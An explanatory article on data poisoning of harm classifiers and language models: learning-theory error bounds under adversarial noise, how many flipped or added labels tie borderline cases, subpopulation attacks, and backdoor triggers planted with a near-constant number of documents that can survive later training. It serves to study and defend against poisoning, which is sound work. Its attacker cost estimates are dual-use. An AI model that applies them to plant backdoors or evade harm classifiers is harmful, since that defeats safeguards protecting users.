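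A learner facing a perfect tie can do no better than flip a fair coin, so no randomised rule can guarantee an error below half of η/(1 − η) under malicious noise. For a long time, researchers did not know whether a learner could reach this bound in general with a reasonable amount of data. According to *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, a 2026 paper by Guy Blanc, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues reached 6/7 of η/(1 − η) in 1999, but could approach the bound only with a sample larger than the number of possible inputs, which is infeasible for text. Blanc's paper reaches the bound with a sample proportional to the VC dimension and also determines the best errors for the other noise models.

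| Attacker | Rule | Lowest error a learner can guarantee | η = 0.1% | η = 1% | η = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | Deterministic | η/(1 − η) | 0.10% | 1.01% | 5.26% |
| Malicious noise | Randomised | ½ × η/(1 − η) | 0.05% | 0.51% | 2.63% |
| Nasty noise | Deterministic | 2η | 0.20% | 2.00% | 10.00% |
| Nasty noise | Randomised | 1.5η | 0.15% | 1.50% | 7.50% |
| Nasty noise, known input distribution | Randomised | η | 0.10% | 1.00% | 5.00% |
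| Label-only noise, attacker picks the labels | Deterministic | 2η | 0.20% | 2.00% | 10.00% |
| Label-only noise, attacker picks the labels | Randomised | η | 0.10% | 1.00% | 5.00% |

Learners approach these errors as the sample grows. In the running example, with 100,000 records and a target error of 3%, a deterministic learner loses its guarantee at about 2,900 malicious records or 1,500 nasty ones, and a randomised learner loses it at about 5,700 malicious records or 2,000 nasty ones.

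The 1.5η figure for nasty noise comes from an attack on two prompts, each with probability η. The attacker removes almost every record of the first prompt and uses the freed records to contradict the honest labels on the second. The few remaining records of the first prompt carry the wrong label, and the learner cannot tell that prompt from the many rare prompts that are labelled correctly. It therefore gets the first prompt wrong, which adds η to its error, and can only guess at random on the second, which adds η/2 on average. A learner that knows how often each prompt should appear can notice that the first appears too rarely, and the best guaranteed error then falls to η.

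This result also shows that no general conversion from malicious to nasty noise can add less error than the one by Blanc and colleagues, which adds about η. Applied to the best randomised learner for malicious noise, their conversion gives an error of 1.5η, and no learner can guarantee less.

### How the randomised learner works

The learner for malicious noise does not know which records are false or how many there are. It looks for a randomised rule that meets one condition for every candidate rule c in the class:

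(expected mistakes on the records that fit c) ≤ ½ × (number of records that do not fit c)

If c is the correct rule, only false records fail to fit it, and a sample of n contains at most ηn of those. The learner therefore makes at most ηn/2 expected mistakes on the (1 − η)n honest records, an error rate of at most half of η/(1 − η). The learner doesn't know which candidate is correct, but a rule that meets the condition for all of them also meets it for the correct one. In the two-prompt example, the condition for the 0.6 threshold requires the learner to answer "harmful" on the 0.7 prompt at least half of the time, and the condition for the 0.8 threshold requires at most half, so the learner must flip a fair coin.

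*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* proves that a suitable rule always exists and finds one, up to a small margin, by repeated ERM:

1. Start with a mix that contains a single candidate rule.
2. Find the candidate whose condition the current mix violates most. This is an ordinary ERM problem in which some records count more than others.
3. Add that candidate to the mix, with a smaller weight in each round, and repeat until no condition is violated by more than the margin.

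To label a new prompt, the learner draws seven rules from the mix and follows their majority with probability 16/19; otherwise, it follows one of the seven. If 70% of the mix labels a prompt harmful, the learner does so about 85% of the time. The number of rounds grows in proportion to one over the margin, so the method is practical wherever empirical risk minimization (ERM) is.

Drawing a single rule each time would be simpler but less accurate. Suppose each candidate flags exactly one of 100 topics, and the data show all 100 as harmless. A single rule always flags one topic, while a majority of seven flags a topic only if at least four agree on it. In this example, with η = 1%, a learner that uses a single rule each time cannot guarantee an error below 1%, which is about twice the optimum.

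A developer also has to decide which attacker to prepare for, because no single learner achieves the best error against both malicious and label-only noise. Suppose one prompt makes up 3% of the data, and two thirds of its labels say "harmful". If a malicious attacker added the examples labeled "harmless", η is 1%, and an optimal learner must answer "harmful" at least three quarters of the time. If a label-only attacker flipped the labels that now say "harmful", η is 2%, and an optimal learner must answer "harmful" at most two thirds of the time. The malicious-noise learner is a reasonable compromise, since its error under nasty and label-only noise is at most 1.5η, which is still lower than any deterministic learner can guarantee.

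### The objection that real prompts rarely repeat

The hard cases for deterministic rules put all the disputed probability on one input that appears repeatedly. Real prompts mostly differ from one another, and a developer could check the labels of the few very common ones by hand.

*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* shows that only such heavily repeated inputs prevent deterministic rules from matching the randomised ones. The conversion to a deterministic rule flips the coin once for each possible prompt, in advance, and keeps the result. If the most common prompt has probability q, this adds an error of the order of √(q ln(1/δ)). Suppose the disputed 3% consists of 3,000 equally common prompts, and the randomised rule would flip a fair coin on each. The fixed coins get about 1,500 of them wrong, give or take 27, so the error is close to 1.5%. If the 3% were a single prompt, the error would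 be either 0% or 3%.

The objection is right about the constants but doesn't remove the limit. An attacker can spread false labels over all the prompts that score between 0.6 and 0.8, in the same proportions as the honest ones, so no prompt needs to repeat. Any deterministic rule will contradict one of the two thresholds on at least half of these prompts, weighted by probability. Its guaranteed error therefore cannot fall below half of η/(1 − η), the same bound as for randomised rules.

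For a harm classifier, the lower figures in the table also somewhat understate the risk, because they count each prompt once. A user whose harmful prompt has a 50% chance of passing can send it again, and has a 97% chance of getting it through at least once in five attempts. Fixing the coin flips in advance stops this for exact repeats but not for paraphrases, which get their own flips. Against persistent users, a random answer on disputed prompts offers much less protection than an error of ε/2 suggests.

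### The objection that the worst distribution is artificial

The two-prompt distribution is artificial. A lower bound of this kind shows that a learner fails on some distribution, which may look nothing like the developer's data. Diochnos notes that critics have often seen this as a weakness of PAC learning, and that it helped motivate research on learners for particular distributions.

However, the attacker needs only a pair of rules that disagree on at most η/(1 − η) of clean inputs. Many ordinary distributions have such a pair. If harm scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and η is 1%, the thresholds 0.6000 and 0.6101 disagree on 1.01% of prompts. An attacker who mislabels prompts in that range can make the two thresholds fit the data equally well. The learner can limit its error to about 0.51% by choosing a threshold halfway between them, so the unavoidable error is about half as large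 as under the worst distribution.

The objection is much stronger when the candidate rules are few and far apart. Suppose a developer is choosing among 20 written policies, any two of which disagree on at least 5% of traffic. By the ERM argument above, an attacker with less than 4.76% of the records cannot make a wrong policy fit better than the correct one, given enough data. ERM then picks the correct policy, so the error is zero instead of about η.

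A fine-tuned language model, by contrast, can represent rules that differ on almost any small group of prompts, so the pair of rules that the attacker needs almost certainly exists. The theorem then rules out any guarantee of a much lower error, but it does not show which of two equally well-fitting rules training would produce.

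## Boundary cases: what share of the data an attacker needs

The limit ε/(1 + ε) comes from an attacker who puts every false label on a single prompt. A real attacker would more likely target a kind of prompt, such as chemistry questions with both ordinary and weapons uses. By the same argument, that attacker needs a share p/(1 + p) of the data, where p is the probability mass of the targeted prompts.

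### Where the labels tie

The tie points below come from counting labels and are not published theorems. They assume a learner that gives every case in the region the majority label there.

An outsider adds mislabelled boundary cases until they equal the honest ones. If the false examples are a share η of the final dataset, the honest boundary cases are a share (1 − η)p, so the tie comes at

η = (1 − η)p, which gives η = p/(1 + p)

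In the running example, p is 0.02 and η is 1.96%, or 2,000 false examples alongside the 100,000 honest ones.

An insider can flip existing labels instead. As before, each flip counts twice, so half as many are enough:

η = p/2

Flipping 1,000 labels, or 1% of the dataset, produces a tie. The learner could then learn either label, and a few more false labels would make it learn the attacker's.

The attacker may not need to corrupt the whole region. If the 2,000 boundary cases cover 20 topics with 100 examples each, the attacker can tie the correct and incorrect labels on one topic by adding 100 mislabeled examples or flipping 50 labels. The number of changes needed keeps falling as the region gets smaller, and it is close to zero for inputs that clean data hardly ever contain, such as hidden triggers.

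### How honest disagreement lowers the cost

Honest annotators often disagree about boundary cases. Suppose a share q of their labels in the region say "harmful", and this majority is right. Correct labels then lead by (2q − 1)p. An added false label reduces the lead by one and a flipped label reduces it by two, so the attacker needs

- (q − ½)p flips, or
- (2q − 1)p additions, both as a share of the honest data.

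With q = 0.7, the region has 1,400 "harmful" labels and 600 "harmless" ones. An attacker can erase this lead of 800 by flipping 400 "harmful" labels or adding 800 examples labeled "harmless".

| Honest labels that say "harmful" (q) | Flips to reach a tie | Additions to reach a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 90% | 800 | 1,600 |
| 80% | 600 | 1,200 |
| 70% | 400 | 800 |
| 60% | 200 | 400 |
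| 55% | 100 | 200 |

Near-equal answer pairs put a reward model in the same position, since honest preferences between them are split from the start.

Taking the majority vote of three annotators on each item increases the number of final labels an attacker must change, but it can reduce the share of the data they must corrupt. If each annotator independently says "harmful" 70% of the time, the majority does so on 78.4% of the items, and the attacker has to change 568 final labels instead of 400. When the vote is two against one, changing one of the two majority votes changes the result. An attacker who can see the other votes therefore needs to corrupt only 568 of the 300,000 votes (0.19%), compared with 400 of 100,000 labels (0.4%) when each item has one annotator.

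Changing the classifier's threshold also moves the tie point. Suppose the classifier's estimate of harm matches the share of "harmful" labels in the region, and it blocks whenever the estimate is above τ. The attacker then needs (q − τ)p flips to get harmful prompts through. With undisputed labels and τ = 20%, that is 1,600 flips instead of 1,000. But the low threshold makes it easier to get harmless boundary cases blocked, which takes only 400 false "harmful" labels among 2,000.

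### What recent datasets suggest about q and p

The best recent evidence on q comes from *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026). They took prompts from WildGuardMix, a public dataset for training safety classifiers, and kept those that three small classifiers together rated as 35% to 65% likely to be harmful. Six students with coursework in language processing labelled 1,275 of these prompts. Their labels disagreed with the original ones on 27.5% of the prompts, with 15.2% changing from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. If the new labels are correct, q for the original ones is about 0.725, and 450 flips would produce a tie in a region of 2,000 such prompts.

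The students agreed with each other somewhat more, with a kappa of 0.55 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). If harmful and safe labels are equally common, two annotators agree on about 78% of prompts, as they would if opinion split 87 to 13 on every prompt. The tie would then take about 740 flips. Real prompts vary around that average, and an attacker who can recognise the most divisive ones will need fewer.

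The prompts in this study were unusually hard by design, but disagreement also appears in less selective samples. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), one human annotator marked 161 pairs of prompt and answer as harmful and a second marked 103, so the second judged at least 58 (36%) of the first one's 161 pairs harmless.

A developer can reduce part of this disagreement. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. Some raters had judged the whole conversation, although their task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others counted a change of subject as unsafe where experts considered it safe. Clearer instructions can correct the misunderstanding, and a more precise policy can specify whether changing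 the subject is safe. Both would raise q. Differences in values would remain, so a bribed annotator could still pass for an honest person with a minority view.

Pooling datasets adds conflicting labels, because their makers use different standards for what counts as unsafe. Qwen3Guard, a family of safety classifiers from Alibaba, has a third label, "controversial", which its strict mode treats as unsafe and its loose mode as safe. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the better of the two modes beat a version without this label on most test sets, with especially large gains on two datasets with permissive standards. A developer who merged such datasets under two labels would start with a lower q even if nobody had tampered with the data.

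The region mass p is harder to estimate because it depends on which cases count as borderline. Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label the part of BeaverTails, another public safety dataset, that deals with drugs, weapons and banned substances. Each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the items, so at least that share of the subset is contested. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* compared models' answers rather than their labels, using 6,000 prompts and seven models. At least one model answered harmfully on 509 prompts, but all seven did so on only 18, so the outcome depended on the model for about 8% of the prompts.

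Based on both figures, 2% seems low for a dataset full of sensitive prompts, though it may be high for ordinary traffic. A larger p means an attacker must corrupt more of the data to cover all the boundary cases, but it doesn't protect any single topic among them.

### Why a low average error hides the damage

If boundary cases make up a fraction p of inputs and the overall error is ε, the error on boundary cases can be as high as ε/p. For example, if boundary cases make up 2% of inputs, an overall error of 1% can mean a 50% error on them.

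A developer who limits only the overall error would have to keep it below 0.2% to keep the region's error below 10%. Kearns and Li's limit implies that no learner can guarantee an overall error that low once the attacker controls about 0.2% of the records, or roughly 200 examples. That is a tenth of what it takes to tie the whole region, because the attacker only has to tie a tenth of the region to break the 10% target.

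Finding the damage by testing on random inputs takes a large test set. Measuring the error rate in the boundary region to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 385 boundary cases, and a random test set would need more than 19,000 inputs to contain that many. A developer who collects boundary cases separately needs only about 385 inputs, but they must have trustworthy labels.

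Ferrao and colleagues trained the same classifier twice on the same prompts, first with the original labels and then with the students' labels. The mean F1, a score that combines missed harmful prompts and false alarms, barely changed, rising from 0.800 to 0.811, although more than a quarter of the prompts in the collection had switched between the safe and harmful labels.

### When harmful examples are rare

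Class imbalance hides errors in the same way. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 examples (5%) are harmful. A classifier that misses a fifth of them but makes no other errors is 99% accurate, and one that never blocks anything is 95% accurate. If the missed fifth is a single kind of prompt, the attacker can give that kind equal numbers of harmful and harmless labels by flipping 500 labels or adding 1,000 mislabeled examples.

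The imbalance depends on what the classifier labels. In the corpus from *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, 53% of the prompts are labeled malicious, but only 1,535 of the 41,944 answers, or 3.7%, are harmful. A classifier that called every answer harmless would be right 96.3% of the time, while one that called every prompt harmless would be right less than half the time.

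Kearns and Li's original definition of learning avoids this problem because it requires an error below ε on harmful and harmless inputs separately, but this requirement is much harder to meet. If 5% of the data is harmful, a 3% error target on harmful inputs allows mistakes on only 0.15% of all inputs. An attacker can give a group of that size equal numbers of correct and incorrect labels by adding 150 examples or flipping 75 labels.

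An experiment with traffic noise illustrates the effect, although its numbers warrant caution. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) trained a small neural network to recognise vehicles from about 9,600 recordings, of which 2.7% were trucks. After Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings (0.5% of the dataset) as cars, the network classified 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars. Its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Dahme points out that misclassifying a whole class can lower accuracy by no more than that class's share of the data.

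The 48 flips were about 26% of the roughly 182 trucks in the training set, well short of a tie. Cars made up 84% of the data, which may have tipped doubtful cases towards "car". But accuracy did not fall at all, and it should have fallen by more than 2 points if the clean network had recognised most trucks and the poisoned one missed nearly all of them. Dahme also reports a run with 192 flipped trucks, more than the training set contained. The arithmetic about class shares is sound, but the experiment is weak evidence that flipping a quarter of a class's labels is enough.

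### Learners that see only one class

A detector trained only on harmful examples has no honest "harmless" labels to contradict a false one. Kearns and Li's theorem on such learners, which lies behind the earlier example of 99 prompts, shows how much this costs. It covers any class with t rules and t rare prompts such that each rule calls a different one of these prompts harmless and the other t − 1 harmful. The rules must also agree that some common prompt is harmful. If the required failure probability δ is at most 1/t, a learner that sees only harmful examples can keep its error below ε on both classes only if

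η < ε/(t − 1)

As in the earlier example, the attacker only has to make the harmless prompt appear as often as one of the rare harmful prompts, each of which has a share of ε/(t − 1).

Every class with VC dimension d meets the condition with t = d. For the linear probe with d = 4,001 and ε = 3%, the limit is one false example in about 133,000 if the developer requires a failure probability δ of 0.025% or less. At the more usual δ of 1%, t can be at most 100, so the limit returns to about 30 in 100,000. The condition on δ matters because a learner could guess which of the rare prompts are harmful and fail with probability only 1/t.

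Kearns and Li note that the theorem holds even for random label noise, whereas a learner that sees both classes can withstand such noise at any rate below one half. For rules of the form "this feature and that feature", they show that a fast algorithm by Valiant tolerates as much malicious noise as any one-class learner can. They also give a fast algorithm that tolerates more by using both classes.

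### When a local majority is not enough

The tie points assume that the learner decides each region separately, but a harm classifier with a single threshold doesn't. Suppose 100,000 prompts have harm scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the correct threshold is 0.6. The 2,000 prompts between 0.60 and 0.62 are 2% of the data. Flipping 1,000 of their labels makes a threshold of 0.62 fit the data as well as the correct one, which matches the formula.

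The prompts between 0.70 and 0.72 are also 2% of the data, but flipping all 2,000 of their labels has no effect. To fit those labels, the threshold would have to rise to 0.72, which would contradict about 10,000 unflipped labels between 0.60 and 0.70. The attacker would need about 6,000 flips across the range from 0.60 to 0.72. Because the classifier has only one threshold, a successful attack would then let through every prompt in that range, or 12% of all prompts, instead of just the targeted 2%.

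More flexible learners come closer to deciding each region separately. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) proved in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* that learners which decide every region entirely separately are always vulnerable. If n examples fall into k groups, adding at most n/k examples is enough to make the learner's answer on the smallest group unreliable. Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this result for flipped labels in *Fragile Giants*. Their proof gives the attacker a budget of twice the group's expected size, four times the number of flips needed for a tie, because the sample may contain many more members of the group than expected.

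Jagielski and colleagues also tested real models. Their attacker could not see the training data and added mislabelled members of a small group of similar examples. It added 0.5, 1 or 2 times as many examples as the group had honest ones, so the middle setting is the tie point. The table gives the average rise in error, in percentage points, on new members of the five worst-hit groups.

| Data and model | Half the tie point | Tie point | Twice the tie point |
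|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, BERT, only the last layers trained | 1.4 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Film reviews, BERT, all layers trained | 3.5 | 12.9 | 30.3 |
| Faces, VGG-16, all layers trained | 24.4 | 38.5 | 43.2 |
| Everyday objects, VGG-16, all layers trained | 29.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 |

BERT is an early language model and VGG-16 is an image model. A learner that followed the local majority exactly would show almost no damage in the first column and complete failure in the last. In the real models, the damage grew gradually. The image models were already making many more errors at half the tie point, while the language model still classified most members of the group correctly when false labels outnumbered true ones two to one. No group fell to 0% accuracy. These results are for groups that the attacker had chosen well. When Jagielski and colleagues chose the groups of everyday objects using a different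 model from the one under attack, the damage at the tie point fell from 61.6 to 15.7 points.

In the work closest to harm classification, Gupta and colleagues trained BERT models of four sizes to recognise toxic comments. They used 269,037 online comments, tagged by the groups of people mentioned. At the stronger of two settings, they flipped two thirds of the labels in one subgroup at a time. One subgroup consisted of 314 non-toxic comments that mention Buddhists, so this attack flipped about 209 labels, or 0.08% of the dataset. Accuracy on new comments of this kind fell by 2 points in the smallest model and by 82 points in BERT Medium, a larger one.

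Across all subgroups, the damage at this setting was 45% greater in the largest model than in the smallest. In large subgroups, model size made almost no difference. In the smallest ones, the attack barely worked on any model, causing 4 points of damage on average. Gupta and colleagues think the models did not generalise from the flipped examples to the rest of such a subgroup. The earlier figure of 50 flips for a topic with 100 examples may therefore be too low for a group whose members the model doesn't represent as similar. Jagielski and colleagues chose groups that were about as small, averaging roughly 40 examples for faces and 140 to 180 for film reviews and everyday objects, but the model already represented each group's members as similar.

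All these models are tiny by current standards. The trend with size suggests that a modern fine-tuned classifier would follow local majorities more closely, but these experiments don't test that. *(A)iSpy* (2026) reports an almost complete takeover of chosen groups in newer image models, with accuracy on the other classes nearly unchanged. Its attacker controls the training software and flips labels only in the last two passes over the data, so the result is weak evidence of the share an outside contributor would need.

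Group size and label counts do not explain all the differences. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that vulnerability varied widely among groups in census data, even under the strongest attacks then known. One likely factor is how stable the model's prediction is before the attack. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, attacked single images by altering 1% of the training data. Among pictures of aeroplanes, the attack succeeded 94% of the time on images that the clean model had classified inconsistently during training, and 47% of the time on those it had classified consistently. The pattern did not hold on a second dataset, which had few examples per class. If the pattern carries over to text, boundary cases are easier to corrupt than clear cases with the same p and q.

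Damage can also spread outside the targeted group, which makes an attack easier to notice. In the experiment with faces, the five worst-hit groups averaged about 38 of the 7,000 training images. At the tie point, the extra errors inside such a group lower overall accuracy by about 0.2 points. Accuracy on everyone else fell by 2.9 points, so most of the extra errors were on people the attacker had not targeted. With the film reviews, accuracy outside the group fell by only about half a point, which a developer could easily mistake for ordinary variation between training runs.

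## Hidden triggers: when a fixed number of examples is enough

A hidden trigger is the extreme case of a small target region. If the trigger is a phrase that hardly anyone writes, clean data contains almost no examples with it to counteract the attacker's.

A dataset of n honest examples contains about np examples from a region with mass p. The table compares the boundary cases from the running example with a phrase that occurs in one in a billion inputs.

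| Honest examples (n) | Honest boundary cases (p = 2%) | Honest examples with the phrase | Share that 250 poisoned examples make up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 0.0001 | 0.25% |
| 10 million | 200,000 | 0.01 | 0.0025% |
| 1 billion | 20 million | 1 | 0.000025% |

An attacker who wants to tie the boundary cases needs more poisoned examples as the dataset grows. Planting the trigger takes only as many examples as the learner needs to pick up a new pattern. If that number is k, the total is roughly np + k, which stays close to k as long as np is small. This is a rough count, not a published theorem.

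PAC guarantees do not rule out such an attack, because being wrong on every input that contains the phrase adds at most one in a billion to a classifier's overall error. To guarantee an error below 10% on these inputs, we would have to guarantee an overall error below one in ten billion, which is impossible if even one record in any of the datasets above is false.

### Spare capacity to memorise

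A learner can pick up a trigger only if its rules are flexible enough to treat triggered inputs differently without getting clean inputs wrong. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) measure this flexibility by memorisation capacity, the largest number of separate sets of inputs that a class of rules can label in every possible way while still agreeing with the correct rule on clean data with probability 1. This capacity never exceeds the VC dimension d.

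A single threshold on a harm score has no such capacity if clean scores cover the whole range, because moving the threshold relabels some clean prompts. If the rule may switch between harmless and harmful up to five times but the correct rule switches only once, its capacity is at least two, because the four extra switches can give two isolated scores any label. A linear probe that reads 4,000 activations has a capacity of at least 1,000 if clean data vary in only 3,000 directions. The weights on the other 1,000 directions have no effect on clean inputs, so poisoned examples can set them freely.

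Manoj and Blum prove that an attack on an ERM learner is possible if the class has capacity to spare for one of the triggers available to the attacker. The number of poisoned examples that suffices is of order

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε′

where ε′ is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail. The number of clean examples does not appear. The proof applies PAC learning in the attacker's favour: some rule fits both the clean and the poisoned examples, ERM finds such a rule, and with enough poisoned examples that rule also gives the attacker's label to most new triggered inputs.

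They also prove the converse. If the capacity for the available triggers is zero, no attack can work for every amount of clean data the developer might collect, although one might still succeed on a small dataset.

The formula explains why the number of examples needed can stay constant, but it greatly overstates that number. For the probe, with ε′ = 10%, it gives about 40,000 examples, and for a fine-tuned language model, d is too large for the formula to be useful.

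### Triggers that look like natural features

Manoj and Blum prove that, at moderate corruption rates, finding the poisoned examples is about as hard, statistically, as learning a rule that resists the trigger. The proof assumes that the developer knows which changes an attacker might make to an input, and in practice developers rarely do.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that without some assumption about the data or the attack, a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature. They planted a backdoor in an image classifier so that adding a hat to a picture shifted the prediction towards "cat". The poisoned images looked plausible and had correct labels. Triggers can also arise without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can be enough to make a model trained on the unaltered ImageNet dataset answer "tennis ball".

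Every defence therefore relies on an assumption, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. Some assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the model's internal representation. Others assume that the trigger is small, or that poisoned examples do not help accuracy on clean data. Voting methods can provide proofs of robustness to poisoning, but their classifiers stay accurate only if common features are enough to classify well.

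Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when one more such example is added to the training set. If some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no basis for a defence to flag the planted trigger first.

They tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, with eight attacks that poisoned between 1.5% and 10% of the data. Without a defence, accuracy on triggered images was between 11% and 76%. After they removed the most suspicious examples and retrained, it was between 83% and 85%, while accuracy on clean images fell by about 1.6 to 3.3 points. However, they trained 100,000 models per attack to estimate the strengths, which is infeasible for a large language model. In one attack with 5% poisoning,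 the measured strength was close to zero because the models had already learned the trigger from half of the data. The method worked again when they trained on smaller subsets.

### 250 documents at every model size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and twice as much data. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran each setting three times, producing 72 models in total.

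The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues counted it as successful if the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, by more than 50. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the share fell more than twentyfold without weakening the attack.

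Model size and dataset size mostly grew together, so larger models might have made up for the dilution by learning from fewer examples. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the attack worked about equally well in the runs with half and twice the data, where only the amount of clean data changed.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. When Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger, the attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that carried a trigger, and the amount of clean data made little difference. By the formulas they fitted, making the dataset a hundred times larger raises the required number of poisoned examples by about five for GPT-3.5 Turbo and three for Llama. They warn that other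 formulas would fit the same data.

The Llama result is less conclusive for harm classifiers than it looks. The clean data grew only by adding harmless instructions, while the number of refused harmful requests always equalled the number of poisoned examples. A developer who enlarges a harm classifier's dataset would normally add harmful examples too.

The required number of poisoned examples also varies between setups. In the German experiment, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised it from 20 to 90. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B with a backdoor that affects how an agent calls tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced the backdoor, even when they made up almost half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. This supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters rather than their share of the data,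 but the number required was more than ten times what GPT-3.5 Turbo needed.

### Whether the backdoor survives later training

Souly and colleagues did not show that their backdoors survive safety training. Training the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo models on 100 examples of answering German questions in English cut the attack's success rate to below 30%. Similar training on a poisoned Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters brought the rate close to zero. But these examples targeted the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't choose examples as well.

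Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a backdoor can survive clean training that doesn't target it. They poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining set of 100 billion tokens, then trained the models as command-line agents using only clean data. They counted an attack as successful on a prompt if the agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the attack succeeded on 13% of prompts for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. With the other kind, it succeeded on only 10.5% for the largest model. Accuracy on ordinary tasks did not reveal the backdoor.

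This attack used about 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times as many as Souly's 250 documents contain. The largest model still issued the command in some cases when the poisoned share was 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the total in Souly's documents. The experiment shows that backdoors can persist, and more so in larger models. But all the models were trained on the same amount of data, so it doesn't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the data.

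### What learned features change

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, propose a mechanism and solve it exactly in a small model. An attacker corrupts a share η of one class and shifts those inputs by a distance α in a chosen direction, which serves as the trigger. A linear learner gives that direction a weight proportional to ηα. A triggered input lies α further along it, so the trigger's total effect is proportional to ηα². A learner that can also form a squared feature in that direction gives the feature a weight proportional to ηα². The feature's response to the trigger is also proportional to α², so the effect is proportional to ηα⁴.

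To keep the effect constant as the poisoned share η falls, the attacker must increase the trigger strength α in proportion to η^(−1/2) against the linear learner, but only η^(−1/4) against the learner with the squared feature. With a hundredth of the poisoned share, the trigger must be 10 times as strong against the linear learner and about 3.2 times as strong against the other. On images of handwritten digits, with η = 1% and the same trigger, the attack succeeded 97% of the time against the learner with the squared feature and 15% against the linear one.

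Seddik and Seddik present this as an explanation of the near-constant count, but it is only a partial one. In their model, if the number of poisoned examples stays fixed while the dataset grows, the trigger must keep getting stronger, whereas Souly and colleagues kept the trigger the same.

### Damage to ordinary inputs

When the poison has no trigger, its share of the training data matters again. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poisoned pretraining data raises a model's perplexity on clean text. The relative increase was roughly proportional to η^a, where the exponent a was not a whole number and varied with model size and training time.

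A smooth model of learning would normally give a = 2, because the best parameters shift in proportion to η and, near a minimum, the error grows with the square of the shift. Halder and colleagues obtain other exponents in a solvable regression model where rare, extreme values carry much of the information. The chance of a value above t is t^(−k). The learner clips values at a level τ, and raising τ preserves more information but lets each poisoned example do more damage. Each example gives information about only one of many coordinates, and the exponent depends on how many clean examples each coordinate has.

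- If the number of examples per coordinate stays fixed as the dataset grows, a share of coordinates proportional to η receives poison, with too few clean examples to dilute it. Apart from constants, the added error is τ^(−k) + ητ², and the best τ reduces it to η^(k/(k+2)).
- If each coordinate has a very large number of clean examples, every coordinate receives some poison, but in diluted form. The added error is (τ^(−(k−1)) + ητ)², and the best τ reduces it to η^(2−2/k).

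For k = 2, the added error is proportional to √η in the first case and to η in the second, so cutting corruption from 1% to 0.01% reduces it by a factor of 10 and 100, respectively. In this model, scarce clean data usually makes a small amount of poison more harmful, but it makes it less harmful when k is below about 1.24. The theory concerns average damage, and applying it to language models requires assumptions about training that Halder and colleagues have not proved.

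More targeted influence also grows with the poisoned share. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, a 2026 study, examined attempts to make models favour one entity over another. A model with 65 million parameters shifted by 3.0 percentage points at a poisoned share of 0.001% and by 18.6 points at 0.1%. After instruction tuning, the shifts were 1.8 and 7.4 points.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

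Clean data can even make a hidden trigger work better. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 poisoned examples intended to make it answer in German whenever a certain name appeared. These examples had no effect on their own. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task without the name cut the poisoned share from 100% to under 5%, yet the model then answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared and never otherwise.

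Longer training does not explain the result, because training on the poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps still produced no German. With the dataset fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect peaked at 59% when 30% of the examples were poisoned and disappeared when all or none were.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples alone leave the model unable to tell whether the task or the name calls for German. Clean examples of the same task show that the task doesn't, which leaves the name. In their regression model, the strength of the learned backdoor, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

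L = 1 / (1 + c/m + c/(a + s·n))

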